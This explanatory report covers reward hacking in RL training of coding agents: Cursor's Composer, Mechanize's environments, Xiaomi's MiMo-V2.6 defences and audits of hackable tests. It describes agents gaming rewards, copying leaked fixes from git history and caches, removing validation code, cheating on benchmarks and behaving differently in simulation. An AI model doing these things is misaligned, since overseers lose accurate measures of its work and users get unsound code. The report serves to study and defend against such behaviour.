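| Average reward (invented numbers) | Hard request | Easy request |
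|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Broken call, example discarded | 0 | 0 |
| Broken call, counted as a failure | −1 | −1 |

With the discarding rule, a broken call is better than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Training makes broken calls more common even if the model doesn't understand the rule and no update rewards a broken call directly. The probabilities of the model's possible next actions add up to one, so when training makes honest attempts at hard requests less likely, it makes the other actions, including broken calls, more likely.

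Having only one attempt per request probably makes this worse. In GRPO, the advantages of the attempts that remain in a group average zero however hard the task is. GRPO therefore doesn't discourage honest attempts at hard tasks as a class, whereas a reward that compares hard requests with easy ones does.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. In the invented numbers, a broken call now gets a reward of −1, so an honest attempt is the better choice even on the hard request. Liu and colleagues used a similar rule for Arctic-SWE.

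In a long rollout, one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final score, so training on that score does little to correct it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later method that corrects the mistake where it occurs. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and recalculates the model's probabilities for its next words. The hint makes the wrong tool less likely and a valid one more likely. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with the hint, for that turn only.

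### Asking questions instead of editing

In the other hack, Composer began to ask clarifying questions when it should have attempted a change. This was harder to recognise because asking questions seemed polite. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and a risky edit could be penalised, but a question avoided that penalty because it contained no edit.

Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a request was vague, since that is often the right response. But however many questions the model asked, the reward never began to favour editing again, so the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the fall while monitoring the system and changed the reward function to stabilise the share, but they don't say what they changed. The new reward had to penalise needless questions but not useful ones, because a ban on questions would have brought back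 reckless editing.

This hack can also make the A/B measure of lasting edits look better. Suppose customers make 100 requests, 60 easy and 40 risky. If the model edits on all of them, and 54 of the easy edits and 20 of the risky ones persist, the persistence rate is 74%. If it edits only on the easy requests and asks questions about the rest, the rate rises to 90% (54 of 60), even though customers get 20 fewer lasting edits. The persistence rate therefore means little unless we also know how often the model edited.

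### Which faults would customers notice?

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time RL gives a model more to exploit, because every step from recording a click to calculating a reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the cheating. Real customers have work to finish and will object, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

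The two hacks give this claim only limited support. Both raised the model's reward while making the product worse, so the reward Cursor derived from customers' reactions did not stop either one. Cursor staff found the problem with clarifying questions by watching a metric other than the reward. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is correct, but a reward that can be hacked does not truly capture what users want.

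The claim is more convincing for faults that customers run into while they are still working. They'll notice if the program no longer starts, if the agent changed the wrong page, or if it keeps asking questions about a one-line fix. They'll also notice slowness and long, pointless explanations, which simulated tests often miss.

Other faults can stay hidden for months. An edit may leave out the check that stops one customer from opening another's invoices, and the page will still look fine to the developer who asked for it. A database query may be fast with a hundred test records and very slow with ten million real ones. Copied code may cause no trouble until someone fixes a bug in one copy and forgets the others. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. All of these edits would probably still be in the codebase by then and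 would count as successes.

Live rewards may even favour some hidden faults over visible ones. Suppose a program crashes because its settings file is damaged. One agent makes the program ignore the error and continue with empty settings, and another makes it stop with a clear message asking the user to repair the file. The customer may prefer the first version because it seems to work at once, although it could later overwrite real data with blanks.

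Waiting longer to score each edit would help, but training needs fresh data. At one release every five hours, a fault that appears after 90 days comes from a model about 430 versions old. Cursor could still use such late evidence to test the reward, by checking whether edits from three months ago that earned high rewards needed fewer repairs afterwards. Jackson and colleagues report no such comparison, so we don't know how well an hour of customer satisfaction predicts sound code.

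Jackson and colleagues do expect the delay to grow for another reason. As agents take on longer tasks, customers will return less often and will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. This should give clearer feedback on whether the work does its job, but it wouldn't reveal a security hole that the customer doesn't know to look for.

### Hacks in the simulated projects

Composer's simulated training also continued to produce hacks. As the model improved, it solved most of its training problems, so Cursor needed harder ones and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, called feature deletion, an agent removes a feature from a codebase with many tests while keeping the rest working. The model in training must then reimplement the feature, and the feature's tests determine its reward.

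Cursor describes two cases where the model found traces of what it was supposed to work out. In one, it found a cache file left by a Python type checker, a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data. The model deciphered the file's format and recovered the signature of a deleted function (its name, inputs and output). In the other, it found compiled Java code and translated it back into readable code to reconstruct the interface of an outside library.

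Both behaviors are a problem in training because the reward is meant to teach the model to build a missing feature, and most customers asking for a new feature have no earlier copy of it. A human programmer who did either at work might deserve praise. Cursor found both cases with monitoring agents that inspect what the model does. It doesn't say how often they occurred or how many others the monitors missed. Xiaomi, whose CodeMidas tasks also start from deleted functionality, searches for leftover copies before training, and its MiMo-V2.6 project went further in hardening simulated environments.

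Composer's habit of looking for existing answers also affected its benchmark scores. When Cursor sealed the repositories' history and restricted internet access, Composer 2.5's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also fell, from 87.1% to 73.0%. Some of Composer's 20.7-point drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation, rather than from cheating, but the drop suggests that its original score was a poor guide to how well it could solve the problems unaided.

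In Sequoia Capital's interview, Cassano also says the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently during RL than in production. In the simulation, he says, it tries tricks that earn a better reward. He is describing this without published measurements, and the behavior doesn't require human-like awareness. For example, if a shortcut works only on machines with a certain folder layout, training can teach the model to use the shortcut when that layout is present.

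Real-time RL has an advantage here, because a customer's real project contains no signs of a simulation. But Cursor still tests each new checkpoint on prepared problems before release. If the model can recognise those too, a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave for customers. That is a reason to make the simulations more faithful, as Cursor is trying to do, and to keep comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in production.

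### From Composer to Grok

In April 2026, Cursor announced that it would train models on the computing infrastructure of Elon Musk's companies. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14 at an implied value of $60 billion, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026), and merged the two companies' product and model teams.

Their first joint model was Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) dates to July 8, before the purchase had closed. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* presents it as a larger, more general model, separate from the Composer line. The company says it will keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of Composer 2.5's size. The training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them records of developers working with agents. Its RL used difficult problems in simulated environments. Engineers specified each problem and how to check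 a solution, and groups of agents then built the environments. The announcement doesn't mention real-time RL, so Grok 4.5 may have learned from records of customers' sessions without using their reactions as a reward.

The same announcement discloses that an old copy of Cursor's codebase accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data. This gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench, which draws some of its problems from that codebase (Cursor Research Team, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Cursor couldn't say how large the advantage was and has removed the data for future models. Real-time checkpoints must also pass CursorBench, among other checks, before release, so this kind of contamination could let a worse model through.

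Later models have continued in the same direction. SpaceXAI, the group's AI business, says that Grok 4.6 received extra training on anonymised records of work in Cursor. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer RL run for the next model, with more weight on problems that take many hours. On November 30, the company renamed the editor Grok Build. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the company kept Cursor's harness and still offers models from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI has extended its access only temporarily. Customers can therefore still switch to a competitor's model in the middle of a task, and the company could treat those switches as a clear sign of dissatisfaction.

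## Mechanize: selling training environments in order to automate software engineering

Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2025, builds training environments and sells them to leading AI laboratories. Unlike Cursor, which builds environments for its own model, Mechanize trains no models itself. It currently focuses on automating software engineering, and its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. Its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, have explained their reasoning in a series of essays.

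In August 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026), citing Business Insider, reported talks about a deal between Google and Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, or about $43 million for each of the company's roughly 35 employees. Investors had valued the company at $500 million earlier that year. Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) reported that Google would hire some of the staff and take a non-exclusive license to the technology. On September 12, Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that Google had completed the hiring deal and that Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August. Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding tools, so it had reason to want these people even if their theory of automation is wrong.

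### A shortage of environments

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) begin *How to fully automate software engineering* by asking why coding agents still need close supervision when models outperform most engineers on narrow coding tasks. The founders agree with sceptics that current learning algorithms are far less efficient than the human brain, but they think more and better data can make up for it. Nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, however much computing power they had, and the founders think RL for software engineering lacked data in the same way in 2025.

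They ask the reader to imagine learning the job without internet access or virtual machines, and without ever working with more than two people at once. Most RL environments of the time were about that limited. Their grading was limited too. It is easy to check whether a pull request passes a good set of existing tests, but much harder to judge whether an agent understood a customer who had no specification in mind or avoided a design decision that will be hard to reverse.

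Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, compare current RL with language models before 2020. At that time, researchers trained a model on general text and fine-tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3, trained on far more text, could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The founders expect a similar change when RL covers thousands of varied environments. Agents would adapt quickly to tasks unlike any in their training, and could eventually learn from their successes and failures on the job.

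The analogy has a weak point. A language model learning from text always predicts the next word, and the text itself contains the answer, so any new book adds variety with almost no extra work. But someone has to build a grader for every new RL environment and check that agents can't cheat it. The founders propose replication training to solve this problem.

### Replication training

In replication training, the agent gets a detailed specification of an existing program and must write a new program that behaves identically. The agent's version is graded against the existing program, called the reference implementation. For an encryption tool, for example, the grader can run both versions on the same files with the same keys and compare the results. Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with obscure command-line tools of this kind and moving on to websites, professional software and games.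 They expect this training to teach agents to follow long instructions exactly, recover from their own mistakes, and keep going on projects that would take people months.

In May 2026, *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) described a public example, a task in which an agent writes an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. An emulator lets another computer run the console's games. The console has no clock or other source of randomness, so the same button presses at the same moments always produce the same pictures. The company left out the few games whose cartridges contained motion or light sensors, because these would have added unpredictable inputs. It recorded button presses that play through parts of several games. The grader feeds them to the agent's emulator and to Mesen2, a highly accurate existing emulator, and compares every frame. Epoch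 AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists sound and procedural tests as the other parts of the score.

This checks far more behaviour than a single fail-to-pass test, but it requires a program with fixed behaviour to copy. Most business software may not have that, because it exchanges data with other services and changes as its users' needs change. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that writing thorough tests still takes a lot of engineering, and that programmers seldom need to copy a program exactly. They also doubt that replication would teach management or planning outside narrow software projects.

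Exact copying has two further problems. The agent must reproduce the original's mistakes, as in the tasks the Qwen Team found where correcting a typo scored 0. The agent also starts with a precise specification, which the founders' vague customer can't provide. Replication training could therefore make agents much better at building software without making them better at working out what such a customer wants.

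### Ten thousand years of tasks

Barnett and colleagues estimate how many tasks RL would need if laboratories used as much computing for it as for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from text. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person who took five minutes on each would need nearly six years of nonstop work. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A run a thousand times larger would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks if the laboratory reused each one as often as DeepSeek did. The founders give 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude, roughly the human effort that went into Windows Server 2008.

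Mechanize works far too slowly to produce that much. It tells job applicants that one engineer takes a task from idea to final checks, usually in about a week. Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, or 2.2 million tasks of 40 hours each. At one task a week each, 30 engineers would need about 1,400 years to write them.

Most of the engineer's week goes into the grader. Ordinary tests are reliable, but the instruction must spell out every detail they check. A language model working from a rubric can accept different solutions, but may give the same work different scores at different times. Mechanize combines the two. The engineer also reads many failed attempts to find out whether the agent or the task was at fault. A failure is useful if the agent settled an important design question without asking the people concerned, but useless if the grader required a parameter name that the agent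 could not have known. In another bad case, the instruction was to push the work to the main branch. The agent scored zero because it pushed to the main branch of its own copy of the project, which the grader did not check.

Mechanize already automates part of this work and expects to automate more. If the volume estimate is right, it will have to, and like everyone else it will then need to keep graders sound without an engineer spending a week on each one.

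### What a task is worth

Two months after the essay on volume, the founders made a case for quality. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that a laboratory should spend more on a task when it spends more on the computing used to train on it. They expected a typical rollout to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, up from about 100,000. At the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for output from Grok 4, one rollout costs $7.50. A group of 64 rollouts costs $480, and they assume that a laboratory uses each task five times:

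500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 × 5 = $2,400

A laboratory that paid $100 for the task would then risk wasting $2,400 of compute if the task taught the model very little. The founders predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task and shift from automatically generated tasks to ones made by full-time experts.

The $2,400 figure depends heavily on the price of a token. The founders use the price customers pay because a laboratory could sell them the same computing. That makes sense if customers would buy it, but the laboratory's own costs are lower. If they are a third of the price, the figure falls to $800. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates $10 to $1,000 for a hard task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. The founders' 320 rollouts are within the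 essay's range for the number of rollouts, so nearly all of the difference comes from the cost of each one.

The argument shows that bad tasks are expensive, but not that good ones must cost thousands of dollars. Liu and colleagues got better training tasks for Arctic-SWE by having an agent repair existing ones, and Cursor relied on many more synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, the opposite of what the founders predicted.

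The best public source on actual prices is a set of interviews that Barber and Denain conducted for Epoch AI with 18 people at environment start-ups, newer laboratories and frontier laboratories.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000; $20,000 is possible but rare |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
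| Contract with a laboratory | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The usual task price is below the few thousand dollars that the founders predicted, although the interviews took place before the year covered by their prediction had ended. A week of a San Francisco engineer's time costs more than $2,000, so Mechanize probably sold its tasks near or above the top of the price range, or to several laboratories at once.

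Total spending on training environments is rising quickly but remains small next to spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

The interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment. The founder of one supplier said that a sound grader takes many rounds of repair. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass at least 2–3% of the time, because a task that nobody passes may be impossible. One suggested dropping tasks once the pass rate reached about 70%. Supervision was the hardest part of growing, since contractors need checking, partly to make sure they aren't handing the work to a language model. Many of the interviewees sell environments and benefit if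 buyers believe that quality is scarce, but Snowflake's audit supports the claim that it is.

Training environments are also changing in the direction the founders wanted. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes suppliers combining copies of Slack, a browser and a code editor, so that a simulated colleague can ask for a change while the agent is still working. A growing share of demand is for environments that simulate office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

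### Are better environments already part of the trend?

Redwood Research agrees that better environments will help but disputes that progress will jump once laboratories have good ones. AI has improved fairly steadily because many separate advances add up, though insiders often expected each one to break the trend. Laboratories were already buying better environments in late 2024 and 2025, so some of the progress in that period came from those environments. A laboratory that moves more people and money into environments also takes them from other projects that would have produced nearly as much progress.

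The author considers several ways this could be wrong. Laboratories might have gained little from good environments so far and be about to gain a lot, but the author sees no public evidence for that. Agents might start building their own environments, but the author expects them to help gradually, long before they can do most of the work alone, which would spread the benefit over years. Laboratories might also stop making mistakes in their largest training runs, but the author doubts this would be worth more than a fourfold increase in computing power, or about half a year of progress.

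The two sides disagree most about how rare the founders' predicted change would be. Redwood Research counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend, including the large-scale training on text that led to GPT-3. A "GPT-3 moment for RL" would be another. It could happen, but since such advances have come about once a decade, there is reason to ask for strong evidence before expecting one.

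In a LinkedIn experiment, Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*) trained Qwen3-32B on about 1,000 real build failures, using two versions of the same environment. The full version copied the company's working system, allowed 50 tool calls, and used a language model to check that a fix had not reduced the tests' coverage. The simplified version gave the agent the same tools but only 30 calls, presented one starting error at a time, and left out the coverage check.

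RL in the simplified version raised the model's success rate on that version's test problems from 17% to 24%, but the model improved only marginally in the full version. A model trained by imitation in the full version solved 12.3% of the problems there, close to GPT-4.1's 15.1%, but it also showed no improvement in the other version. The test set was small, so differences of a few points may be chance. Still, if skills don't carry over between two versions of one company's build system, the founders are right that training on a narrow range of tasks produces agents with a narrow range of skills.

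The agent had learned a routine for the most common type of error, which helps explain the result. About 81% of the errors involved dependencies, the outside packages that a program relies on. After RL, 71% of the agent's tool calls ran the build and 14% upgraded a dependency. When Zhu and colleagues trained the agent for 3,000 steps instead of 1,000, its success rate rose to 65% because it had started removing the validation code.

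Zhu and colleagues did not try a wider range of environments, so they tested the founders' account of the problem but not their proposed solution. CodeMidas comes closer to testing the solution, because rebuilding deleted functionality across thousands of codebases is close to replication training. The model that Ye and colleagues trained this way improved on all five benchmarks they tried, including an 11.7-point gain on repairing reported issues, a different kind of task from those it trained on. It also explored codebases more and checked its work in more varied ways, which would help with most programming. Training on more good tasks produced better results. These results favour the founders' view, but the benchmarks cover only automatically graded programming tasks, and the gains are the size one would expect from ordinary progress.

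### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, publishes the best-known measure of whether progress has sped up, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The tasks are mostly software work with a clear way to check the result. The figures up to GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and do not include a correction in March that lowered recent values by up to 20%.

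| Model | Released or tested | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

In a 2025 essay, Redwood Research wrote that a simple extrapolation would put the horizon at a month of human work in three years. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, that requires a doubling about every six and a half months, which matches the average since 2019. The extrapolation was too slow, because the horizon doubled about every three and a half months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. But METR had already measured a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, so the faster pace began before the essay appeared. No further jump is visible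 up to February 2026, so Redwood Research was right on that point, at least for those six months. The horizons can't show how much of the faster pace came from better environments.

After February, the measure is no longer informative. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short to test such models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result also depends on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. The horizon is about 24 times as long if cheating counts as success as it is if cheating counts as failure. That difference is more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress even at the 89-day rate. A jump on the chart could therefore reflect either greater ability or more successful cheating.

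Yang and colleagues make the related complaint that public benchmarks can understate an agent's ability when a test rejects correct work and overstate it when the agent has access to the answer. Mechanize's founders have a financial interest in making such complaints. But the GPT-5.6 Sol result suggests that careful grading is now needed both to train agents and to find out whether the founders' prediction is coming true.

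### First and last to be automated

Erdil and his co-founders expected agents to move engineers' time from writing code to planning features, testing and coordinating teams. They did not expect engineers to lose their jobs as soon as agents wrote most of the code. Compilers, which turn readable code into machine instructions, long ago took over nearly all writing of machine code. A web page that loads more posts as the user scrolls took a lot of custom code in 2000 and now takes a few lines. Employment of software engineers grew throughout these changes.

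They use "full automation" to mean that technology companies no longer need anyone with software expertise. This would require an AI system that can do nearly everything a person can do at a computer, and by then AI would probably have taken over many other office jobs. Software engineering could therefore be among the last white-collar jobs to disappear, even though it may be among the first in which AI does much of the work.

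Much of this follows from the definition of full automation. If a company kept one engineer in ten, its software engineering would not be fully automated, but nine in ten engineers would have lost their jobs. The history of compilers also offers limited reassurance. Compilers made programming cheaper, which created more work, but only people could do that work. If agents can do the new work too, employment might not grow with demand for software.

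So far, the effects seem to fall mainly on young workers. The Stanford "Canaries" study tracks employment in jobs that AI could affect. In its August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, though there was no general loss of jobs. This is consistent with the founders' short-term prediction, but it is unclear who will become the experienced engineers if companies hire fewer beginners.

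Economists disagree about how far AI is responsible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back at about the time chatbots became popular. Slower hiring often hurts beginners first. The gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI is some evidence that AI played a role, but many of the exposed jobs are in the industries that overhired. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to official Danish records for 11 exposed occupations, including software development, and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Their data end before coding agents became capable of long tasks, so they can't rule out a later effect.

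### The objection to going faster

Critics of Mechanize object to its aim as well as its forecasts. AI laboratories rely heavily on software engineers, so agents that replace them would speed up AI development and leave less time to learn how to control it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presents the most extreme version of this danger. They argue that current training methods give AI systems motives that nobody chose, and that once a system is strong enough to resist correction, its makers will have no chance to fix their mistakes and it will kill everyone in pursuit of its own goals.

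Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the book offers almost no evidence. They consider its examples of strange AI behaviour, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, rare and humanlike. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced humans with desires that no one could have predicted. The founders answer that evolution acts only through genes, whereas training adjusts every weight in the model directly, so its results should be easier to predict. They also expect a long period in which AI systems can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world, when developers could find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

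The founders fairly complain that a theory is very hard to check if it makes no predictions about present systems. Their own arguments are weaker when applied to coding agents. If models reliably become what training rewards, then a grader that accepts cheating will reliably produce models that cheat, as LinkedIn's grader did. It matters little whether a human would have been tempted to do the same. Fixing problems as they arise also requires someone to notice them, and faster progress leaves less time to do so at each stage. The record up to GPT-5 also cannot show that a fix will still work on a system able to resist correction, which is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares. The founders themselves list reward hacking among the most plausible future risks.

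Their other defence is that full automation will happen anyway. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) point out that inventors often reach the same result independently, as when two men on different continents discovered the modern way of making aluminium in 1886. They argue that societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, as the United States nearly did with nuclear power, but not one that offers a large and immediate advantage, such as nuclear weapons. On this view, people can only choose whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. The founders would hasten it because they expect it to bring great wealth and medical cures for people alive today.

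Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects this determinism and argues that people can influence which technologies arrive first. The founders concede that societies can delay a technology, so the safety objection, which is about timing, stands even if automation is inevitable. Their examples also weaken the case for Mechanize, because if others would soon have built the same environments, the company has brought both the cures and the dangers forward very little. If it has made a real difference, each year gained could save lives through earlier treatments but leave a year less for safety research. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely a disaster is, not on whether automation is inevitable.

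## MiMo-V2.6: agents that look up the answer, and environments hardened against it

Most coding tasks for RL reuse bugs that programmers have already fixed, so an agent can sometimes find the existing fix instead of working out its own. Xiaomi encountered this problem while training MiMo-V2.6, a pair of models it described in October 2026, and built several layers of defence against it.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi used RL to train two models, one with about a trillion parameters and a smaller one, Flash, with 310 billion. Each training step ran 1,568 tasks 16 times each, for about 25,000 rollouts, and roughly two-thirds of the tasks were coding. RL cost $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for Flash. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark that shares its name with Together AI's agent, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%. The team could not read 25,000 rollouts per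 step, so it needed software to find out how its agents had earned their rewards.

In repair tasks, agents kept looking up the published fix. One agent, assigned to correct a misleading error message in the astronomy library Astropy, went to the project's public site for the current version of the file, which already contained the correction. Another read the public history of a bug report in the web framework Django to see how the developers had closed it. Others installed a newer release of the package they had to repair, or copied the whole current project, to read the fix. The agents stated their aim in their written reasoning. On a task from Sphinx, one wrote that the issue was "likely fixed in later versions" and went looking for them.

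### Why a reset leaves the answer behind

Git, which most projects use to record their history, saves each version of a project as a snapshot. Branches are names that point to snapshots. Resetting a project moves a branch to an earlier snapshot without deleting the later ones, as Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* Even if someone deletes every name that points to a later snapshot, the snapshot stays in Git's storage until a clean-up removes it, and by default the clean-up keeps recent ones. A task builder who copies a whole project and resets it may therefore give the agent the fix along with the bug.

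To check the task, the builder has to apply the human fix at least once and confirm that the tests then pass. This can leave copies of the new code in compiled files, logs and caches. Many projects are also installed on the machine as a package, so there may be a second copy of the source outside the repository. When the task is to rebuild a deleted feature, these places may still contain it.

With network access, the agent can also reach newer releases, the corrected files and the discussion of the bug, all of which are public for an open-source project. Cutting the connection removes these sources, but it also blocks online documentation and package downloads, so the packages the project depends on have to be in the container from the start.

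Cleaning the environment can't remove a model's memory of the corrected code, which a frontier model may have read during pretraining. Gui counts recall as honest work because the model had the knowledge before the task began, but an agent that remembers a fix gets no more practice in debugging than one that copies it.

### How much copying pays

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on how such leaks affect the reward. The team, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on a mixture of bug fixes, command-line work, office tasks and feature building. In the feature-building tasks, called CodeWorld, the agent works from a requirements document. In a screening round, a model failed all eight attempts on 83% of these tasks.

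Some agents found finished versions of the missing code in build folders, duplicate source directories, package archives and caches. In one early run, copying occurred in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts but in 42.84% of the rewarded ones. From these two figures we can work out how much more often a rollout with copying succeeded than one without:

(42.84 / 12.33) / (57.16 / 87.67) ≈ 5.3

Copying may not explain the whole gap, since the tasks with leaks could have been easier in other ways. But training strongly tends to make a behaviour more common when it succeeds about five times as often as the alternative. In this run, more than two in five of the successes the model learned from involved copied code.

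Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files against tampering. The figures show how serious the problem was before these changes, but they don't report how often copying occurred afterwards, so it's unclear how well the changes worked.

### Xiaomi's defences, in order

Xiaomi's first defence was to train the model on examples made from cheating seen in early experiments. The team added them during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and RL. In each example, MiMo reflects on the flaw in its reasoning, rewrites the turn where it went wrong, and continues with actions that the task allows. The original mistake remains recognisable, so the model sees it along with the correction. Of Xiaomi's defences, this one has the least evidence behind it. The team says the examples improved the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches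 what its developers want, but doesn't report cheating rates with and without them.

The team then deleted build logs, test output, leftover patches and compiled files, and cleared caches inside and outside the repository. It kept each project's history up to the starting commit and removed everything later. The containers could not reach the public fixes, but they kept the outside packages needed to rebuild the project. The team also instructed the agent not to retrieve existing solutions.

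To check its tasks, Xiaomi had a coding agent make four ordinary attempts at each one, whereas Snowflake's auditing agent deliberately wrote wrong patches. Xiaomi's auditing agent then wrote down what a correct solution required, judged each patch against that, and compared its judgment with the test result. The tests might be too loose if a patch passed but looked wrong, or too strict if it failed but looked right. The auditor also read the record of each attempt, which could reveal that the coding agent had looked up the answer. Where a task had a human fix, the team ran the task's tests eight times to find unstable results.

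After the cleaning, the team gave a dedicated hack agent examples of known leaks and told it to look for new ones in the prepared environments. It found many that had never appeared in training and that the cleaning had missed. The team closed them and ran the agent again, and it found more. They repeated this until it could not find a successful exploit in any of the environments.

The last layer worked during training. The team regularly audited stored rollouts and used what it found to fix the environments. A second model also graded many of the coding attempts as they came in. This grader received all the attempts at a task together and could run its own tests. If it confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked or outside answer, it set the reward to zero before the training system calculated the advantages.

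In the earlier example of eight rollouts, one agent debugs the code and another copies the fix. Xiaomi's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so without the grader both passes would get an advantage of +0.75. When the grader sets the copy's reward to zero, the mean reward falls to 0.125, so the honest pass gets +0.875 and the copy gets −0.125. If the copy were the only pass in the group, every reward would become zero, and the model would learn nothing from the task instead of learning to copy.

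Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout both final training runs. If that means 2% of all rollouts, up to 500 per step could still have involved confirmed cheating. The figure also excludes any copying that the audits missed, which kept its full reward. Xiaomi did not publish a comparison run without the defences, so we can't say how much of the low rate is due to any one layer.

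The team trained Flash on coding tasks with and without the side-by-side grader. Without it, the model increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed validation, and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. With it, the patches tended to be smaller and stayed within the request. However, the grader also ranks passing solutions by quality, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of catching cheats. Poolside, which also develops coding models, reached a similar conclusion about reading the whole attempt. Its *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes agents searching the local history of SWE-bench Pro tasks and argues that a reward based on the outcome alone is no longer enough.

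### What a failed search shows

Xiaomi's stopping rule is sensible, but it depends on how well the hack agent searches. When that agent finds no hack, the team might still find one with a different model, different instructions or more time. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows how much the results can change with a better searcher.

Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked a model to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Snowflake audited this same weakness in the Arctic-SWE project. It is a different problem from a leaked answer, but the search for it follows the same logic. The model saw the issue, the failing tests and, in most runs, the first 30 lines of the human fix. Another model then wrote small programs that ran the patch and the human fix on the same inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing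 patch behaved differently from the human fix on at least one input.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 (22.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs | 28, 29 and 28 (57.8% on average) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, all three runs combined | 35 (71.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the human fix, three runs | 14, 18 and 15 (32.0% on average) |

The tasks and tests were the same in every row. An auditor who stopped after Sonnet 4 would have missed at least 24 tasks that the newer model could exploit. Repeating the search also helped, since no single run of Sonnet 5.5 found more than 29 exploitable tasks.

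These rates depend partly on which differences are counted, since a patch that behaves differently from the human fix may be a valid alternative. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the issue mentions, Sonnet 5.5's average fell from 57.8% to 21.8%. The sample is also small and comes from only two projects. Neither point affects the comparison between the two attackers much, because the stronger model found more under the stricter definition too (21.8% against 8.2%).

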